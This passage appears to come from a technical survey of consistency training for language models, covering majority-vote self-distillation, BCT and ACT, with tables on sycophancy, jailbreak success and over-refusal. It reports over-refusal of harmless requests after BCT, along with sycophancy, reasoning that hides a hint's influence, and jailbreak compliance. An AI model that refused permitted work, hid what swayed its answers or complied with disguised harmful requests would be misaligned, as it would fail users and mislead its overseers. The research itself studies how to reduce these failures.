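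Most of this improvement came from the majority vote. When trained with only the consensus cross-entropy loss, Qwen gained 11.68 points of agreement and 8.36 points of F1. The alignment loss therefore added about half a point of F1 and did not improve agreement, and it requires developers to choose six extra settings.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives results for Qwen on eight of them. Hejabi and colleagues measured the quality of the majority answers before training, on items held out from the training data. They used a separate test set for the other columns.

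| Dataset and task | Items with a strict majority | F1 of the majority answer | Mean F1, before → after | Agreement rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze: choose a story's ending | 100% | 89.2 | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2 → 97.3 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 97.0% | 83.1 | 77.9 → 81.6 | 85.1 → 93.4 |
| ANLI R1: the same, with harder examples | 93.0% | 66.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3 → 78.9 |
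| WinoGrande: what does a word refer to? | 100% | 57.6 | 54.4 → 65.0 | 68.9 → 77.3 |
| HellaSwag: choose what comes next | 67.7% | 37.8 | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9 → 77.0 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 91.6% | 38.7 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
| CB: does one text imply another? | 78.6% | 35.8 | 31.7 → 31.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 |
| WiC: same sense of a word in two sentences? | 99.6% | 1.2 | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 87.0 |

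ANLI R1 is the clearest case for voting, because the majority answer was far better than the answer under a typical template and training closed much of the gap. The HellaSwag result is harder to explain, because the model started from majority answers with an F1 of 37.8 and finished at 70.3. Perhaps the wrong answers followed no pattern, which made the right ones easier to learn. Some of the gain may also come from training on the model's own answers, regardless of voting, as it did for T0 on the same dataset. Hejabi and colleagues did not run the control that would distinguish these explanations.

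The losses use no labels, but Hejabi and colleagues picked the settings for each dataset by hand and kept the saved copy of the model with the highest F1 on labelled validation items. A developer without labels would need another rule for when to stop training, and might get worse results.

### Other datasets and new templates

Hejabi and colleagues then trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on the others. Across 80 pairs of training and test datasets, F1 rose by 7.61 points on average and agreement by 7.49. F1 improved in 74 pairs and agreement in 64. Training on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, raised F1 the most, by an average of 11.84 points from only 300 training items. These averages exclude models trained on CB, WSC or WiC, because the method had already done poorly on those datasets.

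They also held back five templates for each of four datasets and trained on all or some of the rest. F1 and agreement on the unseen templates generally improved with more training templates, though results on one dataset dipped slightly when the number rose from five to ten.

A larger comparison gave less encouraging results on transfer to new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 labelled datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from different kinds of task. One of their methods, PPCL, penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities under two prompt templates. On familiar tasks, it gave both Llama models the lowest divergence between templates of any method in the comparison, but that advantage disappeared on the new tasks. The gap between the best and worst template remained at 40–57%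 of performance with every method.

This doesn't refute the earlier result, because PPCL trains on correct labels and Sadrieh and Štefánik tested neither swarm distillation nor Flip-Flop Consistency. But Hejabi and colleagues' datasets are closely related. Moving from COPA to StoryCloze, for example, is a much smaller change than moving to a new kind of task.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also found that training on varied templates alone achieved most of the consistency that the penalty was meant to add. It worked best with one template at a time. When they put all of an item's templates into the same update, the changes from different templates conflicted in direction on 57–64% of the parameters. Flip-Flop Consistency averages its loss over all of an item's templates, so it might be better to count the votes first and then train on the winning answer one template at a time.

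### When the majority is wrong

Voting relies on the model's correct answers coinciding while its errors are scattered. Before training, Qwen had a strict majority answer on 93.9% of the validation items, but those answers had an F1 of only 59.5, so the model was consistent far more often than it was correct.

On WSC and WiC, training raised agreement and slightly lowered F1, because the majority answers were too poor to learn from. WiC is the extreme case, with a majority on nearly every item and an F1 of 1.2. A score that low probably means that the model almost never said that a word had the same sense in both sentences. For example, if half of 1,000 items are true matches, a model that correctly identifies three of them and answers "no" to everything else has an F1 of 1.2 and an accuracy of 50.3%. The templates agree almost perfectly on WiC because the model had more or less collapsed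 to a single answer before training, and training on the majority answer can only reinforce that.

The problem depends on the model as well as the dataset. On WSC, Llama's F1 rose from 44.7 to 54.6 and its agreement rate from 52.3 to 88.8. On WiC, Llama did worse than Qwen, losing more than five points of F1. A developer could not have used high agreement before training to tell which datasets to avoid, since Qwen's agreement rate at that stage was practically the same on WiC as on RTE and StoryCloze.

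The method guards against bad pseudo-labels mainly by skipping items without a majority answer, but this protection is limited. With two labels and an odd number of templates, one label always has a majority, so StoryCloze and WinoGrande, with five templates each, show 100% in the table. With two labels and ten templates, an item is skipped only if the templates split five to five. The rule has more effect on HellaSwag, where at least three of the four templates must agree on one of four options. It does not protect against collapse, because a model that always gives the same answer always has a majority.

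To check for collapse, Hejabi and colleagues took the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the answer begins, averaged them over each item's templates, and grouped the items by correct label. If training had made everything look alike, the groups would have moved closer together. On RTE, the average distance between groups rose from 0.028 to 0.032, while the distance of items from the centre of their own group fell from 0.022 to 0.018. The three ANLI datasets showed the same pattern. On CB the groups did move closer together, from 0.018 to 0.015, and on WSC and WiC they were barely separated before training. The check is useful, but it needs the correct labels and comes after training.

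### Longer answers

Majority voting requires answers that can match exactly. If a bank's customers ask in ten different ways how to close a savings account, a model will probably write ten different paragraphs. Each would get one vote, so Flip-Flop Consistency would skip the item. Hejabi and colleagues tested only short, discrete labels and left open-ended text to future work.

Majority voting can still be used on long answers if each ends in a short final answer. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) sample several solutions to a maths or science problem and find the most common final answer. They give one of the solutions that reached it to a frozen copy of the model, which then supplies a target for every token as the model writes its own solution without seeing that one. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by up to 12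 points, and the trained model solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts before training. This shows that a majority answer can guide long reasoning, but not that it fixes sensitivity to wording, because the solutions to each problem are all sampled from the same prompt. *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that some reinforcement-learning methods do use different wordings, taking the majority answer to one version of a prompt as the pseudo-label for another.

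Advice and explanations have no final answer to count. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, consider majority votes and similar signals unsuitable for such text, and warn that these signals can reinforce a model's own errors. They instead score each response by the probability a second model assigns to it. *Semantic Voting* (2025) replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It converts each sampled response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and favours the responses closest on average to the rest.

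*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains Llama 3.1 8B in a system that looks up documents before it answers. Each answer is rewarded for sharing words and word pairs with the model's answers to paraphrases of the same question. This measure is crude, since "this is safe" and "this is not safe" differ by only one word. The paper also describes a risk of collapse into generic answers and adds a small KL penalty.

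On ELI5, a collection of questions that call for plain explanations, consistency between answers rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, as judged by another language model. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, also with long answers, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but the share judged correct fell from 61% to 59%.

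## Copying the answer given to the plain prompt

A majority vote gives every wording the same weight, which makes sense when no wording is better than another. But when a question contains the user's guess, the guess pushes the model towards one option. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) therefore uses only the model's answer to the plain prompt as the target. Because it copies a single answer, it also works on long answers that would never match in a vote.

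Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method (BCT) to address reasoning that models write to justify a hinted answer. Their main results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, later used BCT to reduce sycophancy in Google's Gemma and Gemini models.

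### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its steps before giving an answer. The steps look like an explanation but can omit what actually determined the answer. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, the user remarks that A is usually correct, then asks a legal question about a farmhouse that burned down before a sale. GPT-3.5 restated the facts of the case one by one and chose A, without mentioning the remark. Without the remark in the prompt, the model chose C, the correct answer.

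The researchers read 1,040 responses in which a cue had apparently swayed the original model or a fine-tuned version of it. For seven of the nine kinds of cue they studied, no response acknowledged the cue's influence. For the other two, between 0% and 14% of responses did, depending on the model.

Some of this reasoning is persuasive. Chua and colleagues graded the coherence of responses to MMLU questions without knowing which model wrote each one. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses, the reasoning followed the hint and was still coherent enough to support the answer. A human rater who can't check the facts might well prefer such a response, so preference labels could reward it. Checking each step for errors is also difficult when the steps depend on obscure facts. Comparing the reasoning with and without the hint takes less expertise, because a hint that the explanation never mentions should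 not change its conclusion.

### The training procedure

BCT turns that comparison into training data:

1. Give the starting model a plain prompt x and sample a response y, including both the reasoning and the answer.
2. Add a cue to make the cued prompt x′. Chua and colleagues added a user's opinion in favour of a randomly chosen option.
3. Pair x′ with y, and discard whatever the model would have said to x′.
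4. Mix these pairs with ordinary instruction-following examples and fine-tune the model on both. In the main experiment, each made up half the data.

The loss on the cued pairs is the usual one for fine-tuning, cross-entropy:

L_BCT = −E[Σ log p_θ(y_t | x′, y_<t)], summed over the tokens of y, with y sampled from p_θ₀(· | x)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the response before that token, θ₀ is the starting model's parameters, and θ is the parameters during training. The instruction examples add a term of the same form. At the time, OpenAI's fine-tuning service could not restrict the loss to the response, so in practice the model also learned to predict the prompts.

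BCT fixes its targets before training starts, and they differ from question to question. A model that replied "nitrogen" to everything would have a very high loss, so BCT has some protection against collapse that an objective that only rewards agreement lacks. The protection fails if the starting model already gives the same reply to everything.

One of the study's training pairs uses a puzzle in which Jane thinks today is 11 March 2002, but it is actually 12 March. The task is to find the date a week earlier. The six options include (D) 5 March 2002 and (E) 6 March 2002. On the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 worked out that today is the 12th, subtracted seven days and chose D. The cued prompt adds the sentence "If you ask me, my answer would be E." The training pair consists of this cued prompt and the original response ending in D.

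The following probabilities are invented to show what the loss does. Say that, with the cue present, the model would write the step about today's date with probability 0.8, the subtraction with probability 0.5 and the conclusion D with probability 0.9, each given the text before it. The loss is

−ln(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 1.02

If training raises the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17. The subtraction accounts for 0.69 of the original 1.02, and the final letter accounts for only 0.11 because D is already likely once the reasoning points to it. Most of the training pressure therefore falls on the step where the hint could have introduced an error into the reasoning.

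To stop the model from learning to ignore one particular sentence, Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the user's opinion, varied its position in the prompt, and added versions in which the user doubts an option. They also varied the instruction to reason step by step.

### Results on nine kinds of cue

The training questions came from ARC and OpenbookQA, which test school science, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For most of the tests, the researchers used 600 questions from four other sets: MMLU, LogiQA, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. They trained on only one kind of cue, the user's suggested answer, and tested on that and eight others. They also fine-tuned a control model on its own responses in the same way, but left the cues out of the prompts. This separates the effect of the cues from that of further training on the model's own writing.

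A cue's influence is how often each model chose the wrong option with the cue, minus how often GPT-3.5 chose it without the cue. For example, GPT-3.5 picked the wrong option 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when the user didn't, so the suggestion's influence was 23.0 percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two responses, influence is how often the model changed its answer. The table gives each cue's influence in percentage points, averaged over eight fine-tuning runs for the trained models.

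| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer (used in training) | 23.0 | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 35.5 | 27.5 | 10.3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 49.5 | 38.6 | 17.0 |
| Black squares mark correct options in the examples, then a wrong one | 51.7 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 13.5 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
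| Examples make it look as if a bet's outcome decides whether it was wise | 34.4 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| The chat history shows the model having already given a wrong answer | 33.2 | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| The prompt includes someone else's argument for a wrong answer | 66.8 | 72.0 | 59.2 |
| Two responses that the model must compare swap places | 51.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues, as reported | 42.5 | 37.4 | 26.6 |

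BCT cut the influence of the trained cue by 86% and that of the eight untrained cues by an average of 37%. Some of this came from further training alone, since influence also fell in the control, by 28% and 12% respectively. Compared with the control, BCT reduced the average influence of the untrained cues by 29%.

Results varied widely around the average. Training on users' opinions greatly reduced the influence of wrongly labelled examples, but it barely helped with a complete argument for a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 tended to copy steps from such arguments, and a bare opinion contains no steps to copy, so the training gave the model little practice at resisting them. Swapping the order of two responses affected the BCT model about as much as the control. BCT can't easily treat this bias directly, because the responses must appear in some order and neither order is the plain prompt. Voting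 across both orders would suit this bias better.

BCT also reduced coherent biased reasoning from 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to 15.1%, compared with 21.9% for the control. That is encouraging, since a human reviewer would be more likely to miss coherent errors. Incoherent biased reasoning fell only from 24.1% to 20.8%, a difference that could be chance. But reducing a cue's influence does not ensure that models explain their answers honestly, and *Consistency Training While Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* reports that after BCT, models mention the cue far less often even when it sways them.

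The method works with few cued examples. With 2,000 among 100,000 examples in total, the average influence of cues left out of training fell by 34%, nearly as much as in the main experiment. Training on short answers without any reasoning also reduced the bias in the model's reasoning by 30%. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that similar mechanisms produce biased answers and biased reasoning, though they leave open why training on one cue helps with others.

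Resistance to opinions did not carry over to rewording. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions, using slang, typos and irrelevant context. They checked by hand that the correct answer had not changed, then measured how far the models' answers spread with the entropy

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of versions that received answer c. Ten identical answers give zero bits, and a split of seven, two and one gives 1.16. The average was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for both the BCT model and the control. A developer who wants consistency across wordings has to train for it separately.

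### What the model unlearned

Fine-tuning a model to ignore a user's opinions could teach it to disregard users altogether. But the BCT model scored about 8.4 on MT-Bench, a general test of following instructions, compared with 8.35 for GPT-3.5. Leaving the instruction examples out of the training data lowered the score slightly.

Average accuracy did fall, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on three harder tasks designed so that the obvious response is wrong. In one, the model must repeat text without correcting its mistakes. The control scored 49.5%, so further training alone explains only part of the drop. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model learned to ignore instructions that merely look misleading. This resembles excessive invariance in image classifiers, except that here the changes used in training were legitimate and the model overgeneralized from them.

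### When the plain answer is wrong

The loss compares the model's response to the cued prompt with its earlier response to the plain one, so it has no use for the correct answer. In the date puzzle, nobody has to know that D is right. (The paper describes one version of the cue in which the user doubts the correct option, and writing that does take a label, but the model's own plain answer could stand in.)

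For the same reason, BCT copies mistakes. Suppose GPT-3.5 had misread the plain puzzle and chosen B, today's date. If the user suggests E, training teaches the model to answer B, which is just as wrong as the E it might otherwise give. If the random suggestion is D, the correct answer, training teaches the model to reject it and write out faulty reasoning for B.

This must have happened often in the original experiment. GPT-3.5's accuracy with reasoning ranged from 58.6% on the BIG-Bench Hard questions to 91.1% on the easier part of ARC. The average, weighted by the number of questions from each set, was about 78%, which suggests that more than a fifth of the targets ended in a wrong answer. Chua and colleagues don't describe removing these targets, and they didn't test their effect separately. Their results show that BCT can work on a mixture of right and wrong answers, but not whether the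 wrong ones helped or hurt.

Pairs with a wrong target answer may be worth keeping, because the model would have got those questions wrong anyway and the pair still teaches it to ignore the user's guess. But a single sampled response can be worse than the model's usual one. A model that solves the plain puzzle six times in ten will produce a wrong target the other four times, and training on that target makes the wrong reasoning more likely. A developer could instead sample several plain responses and keep one that reached the majority answer, though this takes more computation and the majority answer may still be wrong.

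Training the model to copy the answer given to the plain prompt restored the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions but did not raise it further. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 was right 48.0% of the time and the BCT model 59.0%. On the plain prompts, the BCT model scored 59.4%, so the wrong suggestion barely lowered its accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 61.7% on those prompts, and the difference between the two models was within the margin of error.

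### Training with true labels instead

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, had tried a similar intervention using correct answers. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim. They then trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to judge the claim correctly whatever the user thought.

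One test used absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without an opinion in the prompt, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these. When the user claimed to believe them, every model tended to agree. The training data contained no arithmetic, but after training the larger models rejected nearly all of the sums despite the user's opinion. On questions about politics, philosophy and research opinions, which have no correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's view up to 10% less often.

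This result required filtering the claims as well as labelling them. Wei and colleagues first asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion and removed those it got wrong. Without this step, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums. They explain that a model can't learn that truth is independent of opinion from claims it can't classify as true or false. The correct label sometimes matches the user's opinion and sometimes doesn't, with no pattern the model can detect, so it learns to agree at random. Even with the filter, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with every false sum, perhaps because many of its correct answers had been guesses.

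When the model judges a claim correctly without the user's opinion, its plain answer is the same as the true label, so Wei and colleagues' method and BCT have the same target for a short answer. The methods differ on the claims that the filter removes. BCT can train on these because its target is something the model can already produce from the rest of the prompt, so the model can still learn that the opinion doesn't matter. However, this also trains the model on its own errors. BCT also copies the reasoning, which a dataset of labels does not contain, and it can use questions that nobody has labelled.

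Labels also make it possible to test whether the model ignores cues or has learned to oppose them. If every training cue pointed to a wrong option, a model could do well by avoiding whatever the user suggested. *Treat Bias as Noise* (2026) addresses this with reinforcement learning on examples where the cue is equally likely to support the correct answer or an incorrect one. The reward penalises errors that follow the cue and gives no credit for agreeing with a correct cue. In two small Qwen3 models, this improved accuracy when the cue was wrong and preserved it when the cue was right.

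Chua and colleagues' random suggestions offer some of the same protection, because they sometimes match the plain answer. After BCT, the model still chose the user's wrong suggestion slightly more often than GPT-3.5 did without any suggestion, so there is no sign that it learned to avoid suggested answers. But their tests of this cue used only wrong suggestions, so a model that undervalued correct ones could have passed.

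### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Irpan and colleagues describe BCT as a kind of recontextualisation, a method that Azarbal and colleagues presented in 2025. The model writes a response under a generation prompt a, and fine-tuning then makes that response more likely under a different training prompt b:

L = −E[log p_θ(y | b)], with y sampled from p_θ₀(· | a)

The generation prompt elicits good behaviour, while the training prompt invites bad behaviour. BCT uses the plain prompt for generation and the cued prompt for training.

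Recontextualisation also covers pairs of prompts that ask for different things. In a hypothetical example, a developer could tell a model to solve a programming problem properly, save the code, and then train the model to write that code when told to do whatever makes the tests pass. The loss is the same, but the justification is different. Both versions of Jane's puzzle have the same correct answer, because a user's guess about the date doesn't change the date. The two programming instructions conflict, and the developer has decided that the model should solve the problem properly in both cases.

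This gives the developer more control over the quality of the target. If the model often makes mistakes on the plain version of Jane's puzzle, the generation prompt could tell it to check its subtraction, and training could then teach it to give the more careful response to the cued prompt. The target would still come from the model and need no label.

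## Matching words or matching internal activations

BCT trains a model to write particular words when a cue is present, without constraining the network's internal activations. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried training the network to process the cued prompt the way it processes the plain one, which they call activation consistency training (ACT). They compared the two methods on four open Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. The tests covered sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

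### Patching activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's list. The running total is the residual stream, and its values after each layer are the residual-stream activations. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

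Information flows only forwards through the text. If a user writes "I think it's oxygen" before asking about the atmosphere, the remark can change the activations on every word of the question. If the remark comes after the question, it can't affect the activations on the question, only those on the remark itself and the text after it.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether forcing the activations to match would reduce sycophancy. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a plain prompt, then ran the model on the cued prompt and overwrote its activations at every layer with the recorded ones, stopping when the model began its answer. On MMLU questions where the user suggested a wrong option, the patched model avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, and the unpatched model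 49%. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%, so the suggestion's influence doesn't pass through any single layer.

The paper's text describes patching every position in the prompt, but its diagram and a post by Irpan and colleagues, the same researchers, show patching only on the ending that the two prompts share. The shared ending seems more likely, because one explanation they offer for the remaining 14% is that the model could still attend to the user's remark while answering, and patching every position would have erased that remark.

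Patching isn't a practical defence, because it needs the plain version of every prompt and a deployed model receives only the cued one. ACT instead trains the network to produce the patched activations by itself.

### The ACT loss

Write h(x) for the residual-stream activations on prompt x at position t and layer l. With x as the plain prompt and x′ as the cued one, the loss is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers:

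L_ACT = E[‖h_θ(x′) − h_θ₀(x)‖²], averaged over all layers and matched positions

θ and θ₀ are defined as in the BCT loss. The target h_θ₀(x) comes from the frozen starting model, so only the activations on the cued prompt can change in this loss. If the target could change too, the network could lower the loss by producing similar activations for every prompt, which would be another form of collapse.

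Suppose the list had three numbers, and one token's activations were (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) in the plain prompt and (2.5, 0.0, 0.5) in the cued one. The squared distance would be 0.25 + 1 + 0 = 1.25. The formula doesn't use any responses, so ACT doesn't need the model to write answers during training, and it never gives the model examples of good answers.

Irpan and colleagues multiplied the loss by 0.0001 because even small updates based on activations can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Africa and Mani (2026) used the same factor when they rebuilt the method in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Their stated reason is that activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more, so squaring them risks overflowing the computer's number format.

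The cued prompt is longer than the plain one, so position 10 may hold different words in each. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every position, the model's behaviour diverged during training, so they matched only the tokens in the ending that both prompts share. This ending is the whole question if "I think it's oxygen" comes before it, but may be only the marker that closes the prompt if the remark comes last. Matching the marker is still useful because the model starts its answer from there, but it leaves ACT far fewer tokens to match. In principle, this makes ACT weaker against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although in practice it still reduced them.

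### Sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues took their training questions from the same sources as the original BCT experiment and added a user's preference for a wrong option to them. Picking a wrong option requires knowing the right one, so this version did use labels, though not in the training target. They tested the models on MMLU. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy without any suggestion. The last two columns are baselines.

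| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Preference optimisation | Answers from an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
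| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

The margin of error is about one point. On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT both raised avoidance by roughly 10 to 15 points, and neither reduced accuracy much, except for ACT on the smallest model.

BCT reduced sycophancy more than ACT did on Gemini, although Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce it equally well. BCT's gain was 3.2 points, while ACT's was 0.7 and could be chance. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with BCT and by 2.5 with ACT. Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and the researchers had turned off its option to reason before answering.

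ACT raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on plain questions from 81.4% to 83.3%, even though the training contained no answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant facts may help the model focus on relevant ones, or that the training prepared it for multiple-choice questions.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

For a jailbreak, the plain prompt is the bare harmful request, and the cued prompt adds text meant to get the model to answer it. Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and added role-play, misleading text before or after the request, or a long list of harmless requests to hide it in. They kept a pair only if the model refused the plain prompt and answered the cued one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs depending on the model.

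Without this filter, a model that answered a harmful request when asked directly would have learned to answer the disguised version too. So the method needs someone to decide what counts as a safe refusal, and a way to detect one.

The researchers measured attack success on ClearHarm requests, which they combined with familiar and new jailbreaks, and on human-annotated jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. They measured over-refusal on requests from XSTest and WildJailbreak that look harmful but are fine to answer. The table gives percentages for two of the five models.

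| Model and training | ClearHarm: attacks that worked | WildguardTest: attacks that worked | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Preference optimisation | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Answers from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
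| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Answers from an older model | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |

BCT made Gemini far harder to jailbreak, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests it had previously answered. That test had only 105 requests and XSTest had 86, so the exact size of the effect on harmless requests is uncertain, though the drop in answers on WildJailbreak is far too large to be chance. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. When the researchers checked a sample weighted towards difficult cases, they agreed with 79% of its verdicts on harmless requests and 91% on harmful ones.

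The model would refuse far fewer harmless requests in ordinary use, because these tests consist entirely of requests that look suspicious. The refusal rate also depends on how Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs. They kept the run with the best harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation data, and some other runs were slightly less safe but refused less often. Developers usually add examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, but the researchers left these out to compare the methods on their own. They expect such examples to fix the excess refusals, but they didn't test this.

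ACT stopped fewer attacks on every model but rarely made the model refuse more. It worked much better on the older Gemma models than on the newer ones. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut successful ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing the share of harmless requests the model answered. On Gemma 3 27B, more than half of these attacks still succeeded. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT makes a model better at recognising safe requests but still leaves it missing many unsafe ones.

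The trained models also refused in different styles. When a jailbreak asked Gemini to play a boastful expert who never declines a question, the BCT version gave a standard refusal. The ACT version stayed in character, warned about the dangers and left out the requested instructions. ACT's refusals generally explained more, perhaps because BCT trains the model towards specific wording.

### Two different solutions

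Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B and found that matching words and matching activations changed the model in different ways. Training to match words (BCT) made the answers to plain and cued prompts more alike but pushed the activations further apart. Training to match activations (ACT) hardly reduced the BCT loss.

ACT applies to the prompt and BCT to the response, so a model can be trained with both methods at once. When Gemini was trained this way, 6.6% of jailbreaks succeeded, averaged over the two tests, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone. The model answered practically the same share of harmless requests. The BCT loss may have dominated because ACT's weight was small, so a better balance might still help.

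### Automatically built preference pairs

One baseline used by Irpan and colleagues is very close to consistency training. It applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs built without human labels, with the model's response to the plain prompt as the preferred answer and its response to the cued prompt as the rejected one. Like BCT, this trains the model towards its plain response when the cue is present, but it also trains the model away from its current response to the cued prompt.

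DPO gave erratic results. For sycophancy, it was the best method on Gemma 2 2B and the worst on Gemini, where avoidance fell from 86.0% to 73.0%. One possible reason is that Gemini already gave the same answer to most questions with or without the cue. In those pairs, the rejected answer would have been as good as the preferred one, and DPO would have been learning from accidental differences in wording. Against jailbreaks, where the filter guaranteed a real difference between the responses, DPO often matched or beat BCT but usually caused more over-refusal.

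### Stale answers

The other baseline fine-tuned each model on answers from an older model. Developers often reuse such datasets because regenerating and checking them takes work, but the answers can go out of date in two ways. Irpan and colleagues use the term specification staleness when the developer's guidelines have changed since the answers were written, and capability staleness when answers from a weaker model make the new model less capable.

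The sycophancy results look like strong evidence for capability staleness. Training Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. But GPT-3.5 was several generations behind Gemini, and the harm to the Gemma models was mostly much smaller.

The jailbreak experiments used more recent answers, taken from Gemini 2.0 Flash to train Gemini 2.5 Flash and from Gemma 2 to train Gemma 3. On Gemini, more attacks succeeded with the older model's answers than with BCT, but the trained model also answered more harmless requests. On Gemma 3 4B, fewer ClearHarm attacks succeeded (3.9% against 33.7% with BCT), but the trained model answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak requests (81.9% against 92.4%). MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with the older model's answers on all three models tested. A developer may therefore lose little by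 reusing a previous model's answers if that model is nearly as good as the new one.

The argument about changing guidelines doesn't rest on an experiment. Suppose a company decides that refusals should be shorter and more direct. Training on a fixed dataset would keep teaching the model the old style, while BCT would copy whatever style the model now uses on plain prompts. The company wouldn't have to rewrite its jailbreak data, but it would still have to teach the model the new style on plain prompts first.

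### Matching other parts of the network

A developer can also compare two prompts in places other than the residual stream. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two of these places and tested all four methods on a wider range of faults.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the numbers inside each MLP, after it has processed its input and before it adds the result to the residual stream. For two lists of numbers a and b, the loss is the cosine distance

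1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

averaged over layers and shared tokens. This measures direction and ignores size, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine distance of zero although their squared distance is 10. The choice matters a good deal. On Gemma 3 4B, a user's suggestion originally raised the share of suggested answers by 53.2 points. Training with cosine distance cut this to 7.0, and training with squared distance cut it to 16.4. Gautam and colleagues freeze the MLPs themselves and train only the attention parts, so the network has to change what information reaches the MLPs.

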